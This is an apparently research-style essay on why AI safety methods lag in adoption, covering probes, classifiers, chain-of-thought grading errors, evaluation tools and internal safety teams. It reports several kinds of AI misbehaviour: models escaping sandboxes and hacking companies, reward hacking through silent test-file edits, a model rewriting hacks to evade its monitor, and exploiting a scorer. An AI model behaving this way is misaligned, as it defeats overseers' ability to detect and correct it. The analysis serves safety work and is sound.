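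With the new design, the team could train on short prompts alone. Training directly on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. The internal signals from the long prompts did not fit in the memory of the team's chips, even on a large cluster, so engineers had to write software to swap data in and out. Running the probe first and sending only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything.

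In the weighted error, the team counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare and a product that keeps blocking innocent users is of little use. An earlier version gave missed attacks a fifth of their current weight. By that measure, the selected probe beat Flash, with an error of 0.9% against 1.3%, but it missed 70% of the attacks that another AI model had disguised as part of a story. The team changed the weights because too many attacks were getting through. With the new weights, the probe still misses 42% of the disguised attacks, and Flash misses 21%. "Production-ready" therefore describes the probe's low running cost and few false alarms much more than its ability to stop a determined attacker.

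An outside researcher would have had trouble finding the problem with long prompts. The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but it did about as well as any other design on public datasets, where the test examples resemble the training examples. Finding the flaw required prompts close to Gemini's maximum length, real user traffic and a cluster of Google's chips.

The project also took the work of at least 22 people, counting the paper's seven authors and the fifteen others they thank by name for helping to add probes to the production version of Gemini. An AI system called AlphaEvolve automated part of the design work. It generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs and found one about as good as the team's own, but it needed a lot of supervision. In a related task, where it had to write prompts that got past the safeguards, it sometimes made the prompts so long that they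 crashed the servers, because the scoring program counted a missing response as a success.

### Why methods wait

A company adopts a safety method when pressure from managers, employees, customers, governments and the public outweighs the inconvenience of using it. Engineers and researchers can help mostly by reducing the inconvenience.

The main obstacle to adopting the probes was that the technology was not ready. The 2016 design would not have worked on long prompts however much Google wanted to use it, and a company that rushed it into use would have had a monitor that almost never triggered on those prompts.

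The main obstacle to adopting constitutional classifiers was the compute they required. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the first version was less practical to deploy because it added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The first improvement, a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, used about 50% more compute than that version. The researchers then had a small model screen everything and pass only the suspicious tenth to a larger one. Together with newer models and faster software, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Adding probes brought the total reduction to more than fortyfold. If the original 23% is the right starting point, the final overhead is about 1%. The gain came from both new research and ordinary engineering, and updating the larger classifier alone reduced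 compute threefold.

Friction with other teams' work is harder to measure. The many constraints that Shah described at Google are one form of it. Some methods also require a company to do things it is bad at, such as managing large numbers of human raters or listening to an independent team whose job is to find faults. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, reports that a lack of standards makes safety measures slower and more expensive to deploy for small developers who build products on open models, which anyone can download and run. It also reports that many of the available tools duplicate one another or don't work together. Most closed models, by contrast, already come with some protection, such as content filters. Common standards and shared tools would help these small developers, and creating them takes engineering work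 more than new ideas.

Poor information flow can delay a method even when it is cheap and everyone wants it. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. The interviews revealed a gap between what the benchmarks were meant to do and how useful they were for evaluating deployed systems, partly because human raters often disagree about what counts as unsafe and partly because nobody was sure how to make a test result hold outside the test. Li and colleagues recommend closer contact between academic and industry researchers. Five interviews can't show how much delay poor information flow causes, but the probes are a concrete example of the problem, since only people with access to production conditions could learn that ordinary probes fail on very long prompts. Google published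 that result, so other companies can avoid the same mistake.

The remaining reason is lack of will, which engineering can't fix. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (October 2026), Gioino reported on a briefing by Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models running inside AI companies before release had often not been through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name any. OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left safeguards off during a test in which its models broke into another company's systems. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions.

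Some safeguards have to be switched off in such a test, because testers can't learn whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm. Anthropic had monitors running on its public products, so it can't have left them out of the test because the method was immature or unknown to it. Cost or friction might be part of the explanation, since a test environment may need its own version of the monitor. Still, a company that had considered the danger serious would probably have built one.

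If the main constraint is companies' willingness to adopt safety methods, more research or engineering isn't the obvious remedy. A 2026 post by the head of an advocacy think tank, *the bottleneck is political will not research*, argues that best practices already exist and that companies don't apply them because nobody makes them. The post estimates that American AI safety has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and concludes that additional effort should go to advocacy. Its author warns readers to discount this for self-interest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which has no such stake in advocacy, also says that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. But the evidence from classifiers and probes is a reason not to accept the post's argument in full. Those methods still needed technical improvements, and a law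 requiring the 2016 probe would have achieved very little.

### How much inconvenience companies will accept

Safety researchers may add to the lag by planning for companies that are willing to sacrifice more for safety than real ones are. Much of their work assumes that a company will accept serious expense and delay, for example by halting a release until it can show with high confidence that a model is safe. If companies will only accept measures that take little money or time, they won't use this work, and the neglected task is to find out which of those measures reduce risk the most.

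Researchers have incentives to be optimistic about whether AI companies will adopt demanding safety measures. Employees who described honestly how little delay their company would tolerate would make it look reckless. People outside the companies may fear that talking openly about undemanding measures will make it acceptable to stop there. They may also hope that a company that refuses a large request will then agree to a smaller one. Because of these incentives, the amount of research on demanding measures is poor evidence that companies will use them, though this doesn't prove that companies will adopt only undemanding ones.

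OpenAI's response to a security incident in 2026 is a partial test of how quickly an AI company can adopt safety methods. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about a month, OpenAI had greatly expanded its use of methods it already had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment, during which staff strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. The largest planned training run remained on hold after the pause.

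Monitoring became compulsory whenever models at least as capable as one called Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, a stronger model, it became compulsory for all tool use. Activation classifiers, which are closely related to Google's probes, check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

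After the incident, OpenAI accepted a monitoring overhead that it put at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. This is close to the 23% overhead that had made Anthropic's first classifiers hard to deploy. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's applied to customer traffic and OpenAI's applied mostly to its own training and testing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 18, monitoring covered most internal and external uses of the company's frontier models, including every internal use with tools. Frontier models no longer had live internet access during training, and each move from research to internal use and then to public release required a safety review. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It had held back a model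 called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet the company's standards. OpenAI took these last two steps despite the claim that companies won't accept such inconvenient measures.

So pressure can greatly shorten the lag, at least for a method that is ready. The August changes mostly increased the coverage of existing tools, and OpenAI could make them quickly because earlier research had already produced activation classifiers and reasoning monitors. OpenAI says it made the changes because of both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy.

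The case doesn't show that the new measures work. Gioino reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. Its earlier monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing in the Hugging Face incident, so more of the same monitoring might not have been enough. The whole account also comes from OpenAI. And waiting for an incident is a bad way to speed up adoption if the first serious one could be catastrophic.

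### When only the careful companies adopt

Pressure rarely falls on every company equally, and *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research could do harm as a result. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The argument has four premises. Companies with better AI improve it faster. Cautious companies, which hold themselves to higher safety standards, progress more slowly than reckless ones. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of safety researchers' recommendations than reckless ones will. The paper concludes that each new recommendation slows the cautious companies, investors move their money to the reckless ones, and the leading company is more reckless than it would have been without the research.

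A safety method can raise the total risk of catastrophe if it slows down the company that adopts it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one are equally likely to build the first dangerous system. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company builds it first and 20% if the reckless one does, so the total risk is 12.5%. A new safety method then cuts the careful company's risk to 3% but slows it down, so its chance of being first falls to 30%. The total risk rises to 14.9%, even though the method works and nobody has misused it.

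The conclusion is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the reckless company adopts even a part of the method that takes little effort and its risk falls from 20% to 16%, the total is 12.1%, slightly better than before. If the method doesn't slow the careful company at all, the total falls to 11.5% even if the reckless company adopts none of it.

The post's author concedes both possibilities and lists three more. Investors might prefer safe companies, although they would then presumably fund more safety work than they do. Business customers might prefer them too, if only to avoid leaks of their data. Reckless companies might also suffer failures that set them back further than caution would have. OpenAI's pauses after the July incident show that a failure can delay a company. The author replies that a sufficiently advanced misaligned system might hide its faults until it is too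 late, in which case no setback would slow the reckless company down.

The author suggests that the weakest premise may be that safety slows companies down. That premise was fair for classifiers that added 23% to computing costs, but it is much less so for those that add about 1%. The premise that careful companies adopt more safety methods seems stronger, but the record is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both left protections off in internal tests, and Google and OpenAI both now use probes developed from other people's research. Careless companies can also use a cheap published method, and they have some reason to if they worry about misuse or bad publicity.

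The argument is strongest against expensive measures that companies adopt voluntarily, and it applies to implementing those measures as much as to researching them. An engineer who gets an expensive monitor running on every model at the most careful company slows that company down, as does the researcher who invented the monitor. The post recommends regulation that imposes the same checks on every company, and moving money from research to lobbying if there isn't enough for both. For a funder who can't influence regulation, the better response is to pay for work that makes safety methods cheaper, which reduces both the careful company's disadvantage and the careless company's excuse for not adopting them.

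## What engineering checks and evaluation tools add

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had accidentally broken the safety rule that whatever scores a model during training should not see the model's chain of thought. Both companies already understood the danger, so they didn't need new research to avoid it. A fairly simple engineering check might have prevented most of the trouble.

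### Why the grader should not see the reasoning

Reasoning text is useful to a monitor because models often write down what they are about to do. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper on chain of thought (CoT), an older model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of the company's most advanced model as it worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o was very good at spotting reward hacking, and much better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the models that broke into Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

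Suppose a model writes in its reasoning, "I can't fix this bug, so I'll edit the test file", and then does so. A grader that checks only the test results rewards this, but a monitor can still find the admission in the reasoning. A grader that also checks the reasoning gives a low score. On another attempt, the model happens to edit the file without mentioning it, and the same grader gives a high score. Over many attempts, training strengthens the habit of editing test files silently, so the model still cheats but the monitor no longer detects it.

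Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The faulty training environments covered operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score an answer by how much people would probably like it and could have graded the reasoning too. Simpler reward programs may have ignored the extra text.

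The safety research organisation Redwood Research lists two earlier errors of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A separate fault had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. An older model, Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear to its staff whether they should avoid this.

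The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes new estimates that Anthropic published in August, which are lower bounds and include three later releases. Anthropic had several times believed that it had removed almost every leak, but further analysis turned up more.

OpenAI found its own error by building a system that automatically detects when a model's chain of thought is graded during training, and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that language models acting as graders had read the reasoning in part of the training of several recent models. For one of them, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Shortly before, Redwood Research had congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its chains of thought free of pressure from grading. Outsiders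 had no way to detect the error, and OpenAI's staff evidently didn't know about it until the scan.

### What an audit would have caught

Redwood Research estimates that someone at Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few hours when it first occurred, by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. It also estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Redwood calls its account of what happened inside the company wild speculation.

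If a fault affects a share *p* of episodes, the chance that *n* random samples include at least one affected episode is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance that at least one of 100 samples contains an 8% fault is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For a 0.01% fault, it is about 1%. The table applies the formula to the shares Anthropic has disclosed.

| Share of episodes affected | Model | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
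|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview, April estimate | 99.98% | 36 |
| 5.1% | Mythos Preview, August estimate | 99.5% | 58 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 93.5% | 110 |
| 1.4% | Opus 4.7 | 75.6% | 213 |
| 0.27% | Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 1,109 |
| 0.2% | Opus 4.6, August estimate | 18.1% | 1,497 |
| 0.01% | Opus 4.6, the separate earlier fault (upper limit) | 1.0% | 29,956 |

The August figures weaken Redwood Research's claim that a few hours would have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. When Redwood made that claim, the only public figure was 8%. If the true share for Opus 4.6 was close to 0.2%, an auditor reading 100 samples would have missed the error about four times in five. The same audit of Mythos Preview would almost certainly have found the error in time to protect later models.

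Reading samples also takes a lot of time. At two minutes each, 100 samples take a little over three hours, while 29,956 take about 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. If an auditor reads 100 samples and finds nothing wrong, the fault could still affect up to about 3% of episodes, at 95% confidence. A news item on the investment platform Webull reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to keep exposure below 0.1%. Confirming that by reading alone would take about 3,000 samples with no leaks.

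Simple random sampling is a poor way to look for this fault, though, because the fault clusters. An engineer who builds an environment incorrectly will probably expose the reasoning in every episode that uses it. If a company has 1,000 environments, reading one episode from each takes 33 hours and finds any fault of that kind, even in an environment that supplies only one episode in 10,000. Faults can also cluster in time. If the small error in Opus 4.6 fell entirely within the last 1% of training, it could have affected up to 1% of the episodes there, and 100 samples from that stretch would have had up to a 63% chance of catching it. Redwood Research separately suggests aiming some audits at the end of training because the last stages have an outsized influence on the finished model.

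A test that needs no human reader is even better. Redwood Research proposes changing only the chain of thought in random episodes and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes, the reasoning must be reaching the grader. Some graders give slightly different scores each time, so an engineer would have to compare the change with this ordinary variation. A company could run this test on every environment before training starts, when faults are easiest to fix.

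All of these checks depend on somebody knowing what to look for. A reader who sees reasoning in the grader's input will ignore it unless someone has told them it shouldn't be there, and Redwood Research suspects that this kind of miscommunication contributed. It also guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel, with nobody responsible for making sure they all kept reasoning out of the graders' inputs. If so, most of the two person-weeks would have gone into giving somebody that job and adding a step in the pipeline for it.

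Anthropic also reviews environments for reward hacks before training. It has found and fixed many problems this way, but it knows the review missed some and hasn't measured how effective it is. During training, monitors check the episodes. When staff tested a key part of this monitoring on known examples, it reliably flagged about 90% of the reward hacks. It missed one of the others because an inoculation prompt had allowed the hack, so the monitor didn't count it as misbehaviour. Both methods worked as designed, and the problem arose only from using them together.

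The staff then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite the flagged episodes so that the monitor would miss them. With one attempt, the model never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. But it has accidentally trained models against their chains of thought, so it would need a reliable check to ensure that it doesn't train them against the monitor too.

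### How much harm the errors did

OpenAI investigated whether its error had made the reasoning less useful to monitors and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. Redwood Research reports two main pieces of evidence for this conclusion. Letting the graders see the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to their scores, and a general measure of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. For a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and again found no change. OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties it measured hardly changed.

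Redwood Research mostly agrees. The investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern its reviewer felt on learning of the error. The rest comes from effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked it down only in those cases. That would be 15 of every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The average scores and the general measure would barely change, but over a very large training run the model might learn never to mention the subject. The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an actual attempt to do damage, and the main loss would be an early warning of the model's inclinations.

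The evidence on Mythos Preview is less comforting. In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. The SHADE-Arena test requires a model to complete a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with almost none for earlier models. By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged its ability to monitor the model through its reasoning. That judgement is hard to check from outside, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors and might have been better at avoiding detection anyway.

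Fixing the error wouldn't guarantee trustworthy reasoning, either. Developers train new models partly on text from old ones, which can pass on bad habits, and training a model's visible answers can also change how it reasons. Redwood Research thinks either of these might matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on this one mistake. Two person-weeks of checking would have protected against only one of several causes of unreliable reasoning, but that would still have been an excellent use of the time.

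Redwood Research doesn't think these errors are typical of how Anthropic carries out safety work. Anthropic's argument that its models are safe doesn't rely much on readable reasoning, so keeping reasoning readable was not a top priority. Redwood Research believes the company takes more care over the measures its argument does rely on.

That defence looked weaker after August than it had in the spring. Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers that stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those classifiers did not run on Claude's conversations with roughly 50,000 contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, because a software label had marked the traffic as internal use. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse. thezvi notes a separate failure in which Claude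 had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation, which Anthropic discovered only in a large review after the events at OpenAI. In both cases, Anthropic had a safety method and wanted to use it, but didn't notice that a setting was wrong.

A company that looks for its errors and publishes them will seem more careless than one that does neither. Anthropic also caught some faults in time. One training dataset for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 contained transcripts with misbehaviour already written in. The models were supposed to learn only how to admit the misbehaviour, but because of a bug they learned the misbehaviour too. An early version of the model was about twice as susceptible to harmful text written as if it were the model's own words as Mythos Preview had been at a similar stage. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the mistake.

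The company has since done much of the obvious repair work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's pause of several weeks for riskier training environments on unreleased models, a new monitoring classifier for those environments, and wider monitoring of internal use. Engineers are also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. This changes the value of an extra engineer, which matters to someone choosing where to work. The first person to check for exposed reasoning could have done a great deal of good in two weeks, but both companies now have people and software doing it. The remaining task is to find the next error of this kind, which nobody can yet describe and which is likely to take much longer to find.

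### The layers of an evaluation platform

Unlike a check that one company writes for its own pipeline, evaluation infrastructure can serve many organisations, because they all need to take roughly the same steps before they can test a model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free software toolkit for building and running such tests. Its 2026 Engineering Playbook documents the rest of its system and divides an evaluation platform into five layers.

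A tester might want to know whether a new model can break into a company's network. The first layer, Evaluate, is Inspect. It gives the model the task, lets it work through many steps, scores the outcome and saves a detailed log, so that another tester can repeat the run on a different model and compare the two. Isolate is the sealed environment where the model's code runs, and riskier tests need stronger seals. Connect sits between the testers and the companies whose models they call. It records every call and prevents a badly written script from spending the month's budget. Run provides the researcher's machine, data and computing power. Scale supplies supercomputer capacity for hosting the largest models that anyone can download, which testers can study without going through a company.

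Most of this work is invisible and poorly documented, and AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation has had to build it from scratch. A researcher with a new idea for a test needs most of these layers to try it on a frontier model, even though none of this work is new research in the ordinary sense.

Petri, which Anthropic released as free software in October 2025, creates test conversations from short descriptions, whereas Inspect runs tests that somebody has already designed. A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the firm where it works. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the necessary documents and tools, and talks to the model under test for many turns. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A third model reads the transcripts and scores them for traits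 such as deception and flattery, so that people need to read only the worst. Anthropic's first trial covered 14 models and 111 such descriptions, far more conversations than a small team could conduct by hand. Petri runs on top of Inspect, so its developers did not have to rewrite the underlying code.

There is reasonable evidence that others use Inspect. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried it for three months and then abandoned its own framework, citing features that would have taken it months to build. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has built its testing platform on top of Inspect and calls it "absolutely central" to its evaluations. Other government institutions have also adopted it. More than 240 people have contributed code, and a companion collection offers over 200 tests. All of this comes from AISI's own announcement,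 and AISI had reason to quote satisfied users. Apollo Research's decision is better evidence than praise, because staff rarely spend time replacing a working system just as a favour.

### When a shared tool pays for itself

A shared tool costs a lot to build and then saves each user a little, many times over. Let *B* be the cost of building it, *M* the yearly upkeep and *T* the number of years it stays useful. Each team spends *a* on learning the tool, runs *n* evaluations a year and saves *s* on each. The tool pays for itself once the number of teams exceeds

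(*B* + *MT*) ÷ (*nsT* − *a*).

In an invented example, a tool takes 60 person-months to build and 24 a year to maintain. Each team spends one person-month learning it, then runs 60 evaluations a year and saves two working days on each, or six person-months a year. Over two years, the tool takes 108 person-months of work and saves each team a net 11. Ten teams are enough to make up for that work. With fifty teams, the net saving is 442 person-months, about a year's work for 37 people.

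| | Teams needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Useful for two years, saves two days per evaluation | 10 |
| Useful for two years, saves one day per evaluation | 22 |
| Useful for one year, saves two days per evaluation | 17 |

A short deadline therefore counts against building a new tool, just as it does against starting a long research project. Upkeep could also be higher than in the example. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* lists the speed of AI development among the main difficulties, because new uses and risks keep making safety tools outdated.

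In this example, improving an established tool looks far better than starting a rival one. If fifty teams already use a tool and together run 3,000 evaluations a year, an engineer who spends three months on a feature that saves half a day per evaluation frees 75 person-months a year. A rival tool would have to find its own users, and because most of them already have a tool that works, it would save them only the extra time it saves over that tool. It would also make results harder to compare. Starting a rival could make more sense when the existing tool can't meet a need, or when a need is so widespread that a poor design in the shared tool is holding everybody back.

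Errors in shared code reach as many people as the savings do. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes a fault in TRL, a Hugging Face library that many people use to train language models by reinforcement learning. One step of the calculation needs a separate correction for each word or word fragment, but a mistake in a single line made the library use the average over the whole text. Training ran without crashing, the usual measure of training error fell, and the models seemed to improve, even though the calculation was wrong throughout every affected run. Nobody noticed until a contributor compared the code with the published specification of another model, DeepSeek-V3. That comparison led to a fix for everyone who updated the library, and it is hard to think of many research projects that would have helped so many people for so little work.

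The formula counts hours saved, but saved hours improve safety only if testers spend them on evaluations that could change a decision. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's AI evaluation institute makes this its first recommendation to testers who are short of time, computing power or access. The institute advises them to decide who will use a result and which findings would change what that person does next, then start with a quick test to see whether there is anything to investigate.

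### What tools cannot supply

Outside testers depend on AI companies for access to unreleased models, and that access has become more limited. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Several testers often have to share one connection with a usage cap, and they reach the cap before they have run a large or thorough evaluation. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks these problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side".

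Better software helps only a little with this. Suppose a thorough evaluation needs 20,000 runs, the cap allows 1,000 a day and the tester has five days. If preparation takes three days, she completes 2,000 runs. A tool that cuts preparation to one day doubles that to 4,000, still only a fifth of what she needs. If the company gave her 20 days instead, she would complete 17,000 runs even with the old software. A funder who could buy either should buy access, but access usually isn't for sale, and getting more of it takes negotiation or regulation.

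Some checks require more access than the ability to talk to the model. Davies and Bearman want companies to report five things about their models' reasoning, including whether it is readable, whether it reflects the computation the model performed, and how much it helps a monitor compared with watching actions alone. An outsider can't check any of these without the raw chain of thought, and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rivals could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. There is a precedent for sharing it under agreed terms. In a pilot assessment by METR, participating developers gave the testers access to internal models and their raw reasoning.

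Tools also can't supply a valid test. Many frontier models now score so high on routine cybersecurity tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them, and Cisco had to write a new one to assess its own models. Harder tests can be very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a version of a well-known benchmark in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. Models have also begun to cheat on tests and to notice when they are being tested.

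Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five of their indicators, but none reports the full set, and the companies use different definitions and test conditions for the same indicators. Running all their tests on Inspect would make the procedures easier to compare, but deciding what counts as faithful reasoning would still require research. Petri's first trial had a similar problem. Some models tried to report plainly harmless acts to the authorities, such as putting sugar in sweets. A high score for whistleblowing might therefore mean that a model cares about preventing harm, or only that it recognises the kind of story in which somebody blows the whistle. Running many more conversations would make the score more precise but wouldn't show which explanation was right.

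Outside tests may also come too late, since most take place shortly before a company releases a model to the public. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or in a company's internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face at that stage. Catching such behaviour early requires testing models during training, which testers can do only if they work at the company or have its permission.

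## What safety teams inside AI companies can get done

An AI company's own employees can watch a model while it trains, read exactly what the grading software receives, change the code behind the product, and object to a release while managers can still delay it. OpenAI's scan for graded reasoning and Google's discovery that ordinary probes fail on very long prompts both depended on this access. Shah told Wiblin that these employees probably have more influence than anyone else on which technical safety measures get put into practice. He said the bottleneck on his own team at Google DeepMind had moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things done inside a complicated organisation. Shah knows this work first-hand, but he may overrate it because it is his own.

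One employee can sometimes have a great deal of influence. Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that a single person was the main author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines for Claude. Olson meant this as a criticism of how few people the company puts on such work. But an outsider who wrote an equally good document would have had little chance of getting Anthropic to use it.

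The power to object before a release is probably weaker than it sounds. Olson writes that former employees said they had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety concerns. OpenAI did delay GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, but only after its models had broken into another company.

### Ten people at a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers what a small safety team could do with almost no support from its company. Redwood develops safety techniques with such companies in mind.

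Discussions of safety cases usually assume a very careful company. Shlegeris takes this to mean one that wants less than a 1% chance of its AIs escaping in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to defeat the safety measures. He thinks competition will probably stop companies from holding themselves to that standard. His scenario instead involves a rushed company that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, although ten of its employees do.

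The ten could collect concrete evidence of danger to make the company more willing to act. They could install safety measures that make an AI less likely to escape or do other serious damage. They could also do alignment research to produce a model that people can trust with as much of the later work as possible.

Like many startups, the company lets employees do whatever they take the initiative to do, so the ten would have some freedom. But they would have little political capital, and could continue only while the company found it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Their measures would have to use few resources; Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. The measures would also have to require very little work from other employees, because the company would drop anything that made somebody else's job harder. For example, the team could run a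 monitor of any complexity over the records of the company's AI agents, as long as nobody else had to touch it, but a rule that every engineer had to follow before starting an agent would have to be very simple.

A reader's comment lists three ways in which even measures that require little from the company could fail. The company might stop information from passing between departments. It might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it sees them as troublemakers. Or AI might automate so much of the work that a handful of trusted people could build the most dangerous system in secret, and the team of ten might not know it existed. Collecting evidence could also be harder inside a careless company than outside, because the company could forbid the team to publish, though it might not believe evidence from outside.

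### Shah's objections

Shah replied under the post that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's workflow harder. He thought Shlegeris was vastly underestimating how complex production systems and the companies that build them are, and how many constraints they are under. He counted even asking colleagues for information as making their work harder, because it takes up their time. He added that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless someone works to improve it, so poor information flow need not mean that anyone is hiding anything.

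He later said there was probably one exception. A team could monitor the company's internal use of AI by reading the records afterwards, without delaying work. This would still inconvenience some people, though probably not much, and the team could win support by using the same records to produce analyses the company wanted.

Shah also rejected the figure of 3%. Ten people are 1% of the research staff at a company with about 1,000 researchers, which suggests they would get 1% of the computing power. He lowered that to about 0.3% because a safety team uses less computing power than a team that makes models more capable, and because a careless company would presumably find the safety team's work less useful than other researchers' work. He thought ten well-chosen people might get 1%, but he saw no reason to assume they would be well chosen, and he doubted that ten random safety researchers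 would accomplish much.

The replies to Shah conceded some of this. One agreed that at least some of the ten would need political skill that few safety researchers have. Another defended the 3%, arguing that much of what the team would want to do, such as monitoring internal use or training a model to give forecasts and advice, is easy to justify on other grounds. A third accused Shah of generalising from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, when the ten would mostly work on AI that their company uses internally. Shah accepted that he might be relying too much on Google, but bet that more employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would agree than disagree with his description of how badly information flows.

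A commenter who sided with Shah pointed out that 3% of a company's computing power is a lot. In 2023, OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, or 5% of that amount per year. A company with more than 1.7 times OpenAI's 2023 computing power would exceed that by giving its safety team 3% of its own each year, even if it didn't care about the subject.

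Shah didn't think his disagreement about computing power mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3% of the company's computing power. Whether the disagreement matters for monitoring depends on how much computing power the monitor needs. If the team uses all its computing power for monitoring, the share of the company's AI use it can cover is its share of the company's computing power divided by the monitor's overhead. The table uses the roughly 20% overhead that OpenAI accepted in August 2026 and the overhead of about 1% for Anthropic's improved classifiers.

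| Team's share of computing power | Coverage at 20% overhead | Coverage at 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Shlegeris) | 15% | 100%, with two-thirds of the budget left over |
| 1% (Shah, for a well-chosen team) | 5% | 100% |
| 0.3% (Shah, for a typical team) | 1.5% | 30% |

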